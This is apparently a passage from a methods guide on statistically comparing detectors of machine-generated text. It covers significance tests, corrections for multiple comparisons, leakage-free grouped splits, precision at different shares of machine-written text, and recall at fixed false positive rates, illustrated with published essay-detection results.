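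The obvious remedy is to repeat the experiment on several random splits and apply a t-test to the differences. Dietterich found that this test declares too many differences significant, because the splits reuse many of the same texts. Suppose ten splits, each with 75% of the texts for training, give an average lead of 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The ordinary t statistic is

*t* = 0.5 / (0.6 × √(1/10)) = 2.64

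which exceeds the critical value of 2.26. A corrected version of the test allows for the overlap by adding the ratio of test to training texts under the root:

*t* = 0.5 / (0.6 × √(1/10 + 25/75)) = 1.27

The lead is no longer significant.

Dietterich recommends McNemar's test when researchers can train a detector only once. When they can train it ten times, he recommends 5×2 cross-validation, which splits the data in half five times and trains on each half in turn. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, notes that later researchers were dissatisfied with 5×2 cross-validation and preferred the corrected t-test.

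### Comparing detectors over several corpora

A claim that one representation is generally better needs evidence from several corpora. Demšar argues that averaging scores across corpora is risky because a point of accuracy may not mean the same thing on an easy corpus as on a hard one, and one very poor result can outweigh many small gains. Demšar recommends rank-based tests instead.

For two detectors, the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test sorts the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and gives the smallest difference rank 1. It then adds up the ranks of each detector's wins and calls the smaller sum *T*. With *N* corpora, *T* should be around *N*(*N* + 1)/4 if the detectors are equally good, and a normal approximation gives

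*z* = (*T* − *N*(*N* + 1)/4) / √(*N*(*N* + 1)(2*N* + 1)/24)

A *z* below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

For example, Nechita and Raschip compared logistic regression on TF-IDF values of token n-grams with a bidirectional GRU on Word2Vec vectors, and published validation ROC-AUC separately for 14 essay assignments and three other text collections. The GRU was better on all 14 assignments and logistic regression on the other three collections, where the differences had ranks 1, 6 and 7. So *T* = 14, compared with an expected value of 76.5, and *z* = −2.96, which looks like strong evidence for the GRU.

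The test assumes independent corpora, but these 17 groups came from a random split of one corpus, and each detector was trained only once. Nechita and Raschip also kept one whole assignment, on car-free cities, out of training, and there logistic regression had the higher ROC-AUC (0.895 to 0.872). One new assignment can't prove that logistic regression generalises better, but it shows that a small *p*-value on familiar assignments is little evidence of how classifiers will compare on new ones.

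For three or more detectors, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks them on each corpus and checks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test looks for the pairs responsible. Two of *k* detectors differ significantly if their average ranks over *N* corpora are at least

CD = *q* × √(*k*(*k* + 1) / (6*N*))

apart, where *q* comes from a table and is 3.03 for eight detectors at the 5% level. In an example with four versions of a decision tree on 14 datasets, the Friedman test found a difference, but the largest gap in average rank was 1.18 and the critical difference was 1.25. So the four versions weren't all equal, but the data couldn't show which ones differed.

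Comparing eight representations takes many corpora. With five corpora, two representations would have to be 4.7 ranks apart for the difference to be significant, and the largest possible gap is 7. Lowering this critical difference to two ranks would take 28 corpora. Using four classifiers on one corpus doesn't help, because the four results come from the same texts and so aren't independent.

#### Correcting for many comparisons

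A study that tests eight representations with each of four classifiers has 32 detectors, or 496 pairs to compare. If all 32 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about 25 statistically significant differences.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Holm's procedure gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest of *m* *p*-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value that isn't significant. Demšar's example has three *p*-values, 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. Bonferroni compares all of them with 0.0167, so only the first is significant. Holm compares the second with 0.025, so it is significant too.

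The simplest correction is to make fewer comparisons. Testing whether any new representation beats TF-IDF takes only seven comparisons per classifier. If every pair must be compared, *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”* describes more powerful procedures than the basic ones.

### Keeping related texts on one side of the split

The choice of split can change how detectors rank, as it did in Nechita and Raschip's results, because some detectors benefit more than others from having trained on the assignments in the test. Between the validation essays and the new assignment, ROC-AUC fell by 0.100 for the GRU and by 0.062 for logistic regression, but hardly changed for DeBERTa.

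A grouped split assigns whole prompts, topics or sources to either training or testing. Each machine text goes on the same side as the human text it continues, summarises or paraphrases. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* is a good example. It sorts passages into topics automatically and assigns each topic entirely to one side. It also uses different prompt templates for training and test texts, and removes near-duplicates. To find these, it estimates the share of two passages' combined text fragments that occur in both, and treats 0.8 or more as a match. After the split, no human test passage matched a training passage even when the threshold was lowered to 0.3.

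Even with a grouped split, information from the test texts leaks into training if the developer prepares the features on the whole corpus. The developer should derive the vocabulary, the IDF values, the rescaling and any custom word vectors from the training texts only, then apply them unchanged to the test texts. The essay study did this. In cross-validation, the developer has to repeat these steps for each fold.

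The worst leak of this kind comes from using the labels of test texts to choose features. For example, a developer might have 100 human essays, 100 machine essays and a list of 10,000 words, each of which occurs at random in half of the essays. By chance, the 20 words that best separate the classes will each occur in at least 60% of one class and at most 40% of the other. If the developer picks those 20 words using all 200 essays before setting aside 40 for testing, the detector could be about 80% accurate on the test essays even though the words have nothing to do with authorship. Sumbula and colleagues avoided this by choosing their 20 words and word pairs from the training essays alone.

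### Scores from different test sets

In the final PAN 2025 table by Bevendorff and colleagues, Marchitan's team has an F1 of 90.5%, practically level with the TF-IDF baseline's 90.4%. Marchitan and colleagues report an F1 of about 99.4% for their detectors, and the roughly nine-point gap comes from the different test sets. The baseline's score also varies. According to Ochab and colleagues, its mean over PAN's five measures was 0.94 on the undisguised test texts, compared with 0.922 in the final ranking.

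Precision also changes with the proportion of machine texts, as the last section mentioned, and so does F1. If π is the share of texts that are machine-written,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

The PAN baseline flagged 10.6% of human texts and missed 9.3% of machine texts. Among 1,000 texts of which 100 are machine-written, it would catch about 91 of those and wrongly flag about 95 of the 900 human texts. Its precision would be 49%, so a flagged text would be slightly more likely to be human than machine-written. The table compares it with the entry that combined fine-tuned Qwen and ModernBERT, which flagged 0.5% of human texts and missed 12.0% of machine texts:

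| Machine-written share | TF-IDF SVM, precision % | TF-IDF SVM, F1 | Qwen and ModernBERT, precision % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 0.90 | 99 |
| 10% | 49 | 0.63 | 95 |
| 5% | 31 | 0.46 | 90 |
| 1% | 8 | 0.15 | 64 |

PAN averages the error rates over subsets of different sizes, so the precision figures are only illustrative, but the contrast is clear.

The same detector can thus have an F1 of 0.90 in one paper and 0.63 in another, even if its error rates are the same in both. Accuracy also changes with the share of machine-generated texts whenever a detector's two error rates differ. At a 10% share, the SVM would be 89.5% accurate, slightly worse than labelling every text "human". Recall, the false positive rate and ROC-AUC don't depend on this share, provided that the texts within each class are of the same kind. If a paper reports recall and the false positive rate, readers can work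 out the precision for their own school or newsroom.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A score of 0.5 means different things for different detectors. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces false positive rates for ready-made detectors on RAID at a threshold of 0.5, ranging from 0.00% for Binoculars to 23.2% for Fast-DetectGPT and 99.3% for GLTR, another zero-shot detector. Comparing recall at that threshold would be pointless, because a detector that flags nearly everything will have excellent recall. *Who Writes What* instead sets each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 5% and compares accuracy at that rate.

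For accusations against students, a false positive rate of 1% or less is more sensible. A good ROC-AUC doesn't show how many machine-generated essays a classifier catches at such a low rate. Nechita and Raschip trained one version of DeBERTa on general web text but not on essays. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 on the validation essays, yet caught none of the machine-generated ones when the threshold was set for 0.5% false positives.

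Because the threshold comes from validation texts, the false positive rate on the test texts may differ from the target, so papers should report both rates. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, a logistic regression on 23 text statistics caught 78.8% of machine texts from familiar generators, and the best zero-shot detector caught 50.3%. Both had thresholds set for 1% false positives, but the regression flagged 2.2% of human test texts and the zero-shot detector flagged 0.8%, so part of the difference in recall comes from the regression's looser threshold.

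A threshold can be too loose by chance. According to the same study, a threshold set for 1% false positives on 391 human passages could have a true false-positive rate between 0.4% and 2.6%. The study therefore also resamples those passages in its bootstrap and recomputes the threshold each time.

A change in the kind of text can change the false positive rate further. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set thresholds for 1% false positives on benchmark texts and found higher rates on real web pages. The errors clustered within websites, perhaps because page templates set off the detectors. An overall rate can also hide a higher rate for one group of texts. At the default threshold, a fine-tuned mDeBERTa flagged 7.6% of full-length human-written Kazakh passages, but 24.4% of those cut to 50 words.

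### What to report

A study that ranks representations should give readers:

- the number of human and machine texts in each part of the data, and which prompts, topics or sources went where
- the cleaning steps for each representation, and the number of settings tried for each pairing
- results for every representation with every classifier, including simple word counts
- ROC-AUC, plus recall and the actual false positive rate at a threshold set in advance, all with intervals
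- false positive rates by genre and text length
- the spread over repeated training runs, and a paired test for any gap that the paper calls an improvement
- each detector's score for every test text, so that others can run tests the paper left out

The table below is an example of how to present the main results, using figures from Nechita and Raschip. Each recurrent network has one bidirectional layer with 256 units. The threshold was chosen to give 0.5% false positives on validation essays. All columns after the first ROC-AUC column are for the new assignment, which has 3,349 human and 10,636 machine essays. The intervals and the precision are calculated from the published rates.

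| Representation and classifier | ROC-AUC, familiar assignments | ROC-AUC, new assignment | Human essays flagged, % (95% interval) | Machine essays caught, % | Precision if one in ten is machine-written, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF token n-grams, logistic regression | 0.958 | 0.895 | 0.8 (0.5–1.1) | 50 | 88 |
| Word2Vec, GRU | 0.971 | 0.872 | 12.0 (10.9–13.1) | 69 | 39 |
| GloVe, GRU | 0.959 | 0.856 | 9.6 (8.6–10.6) | 65 | 43 |
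| fastText, GRU | 0.972 | 0.896 | 4.3 (3.6–5.0) | 61 | 61 |
| Word2Vec, LSTM | 0.973 | 0.876 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | 58 | 60 |
| GloVe, LSTM | 0.964 | 0.876 | 8.1 (7.2–9.0) | 66 | 48 |
| fastText, LSTM | 0.955 | 0.890 | 1.3 (1.0–1.8) | 50 | 80 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the essays | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.06 (0.02–0.2) | 74 | 99 |

Word2Vec with the LSTM ranks second in the first ROC-AUC column, but the later columns show that it flags more than eight times as many people as its threshold was meant to allow. The intervals reflect only the choice of essays within this assignment, so a complete table would add several more held-out assignments and repeated training runs. It would also test logistic regression on the averaged word vectors, a comparison needed to choose between TF-IDF and fastText.
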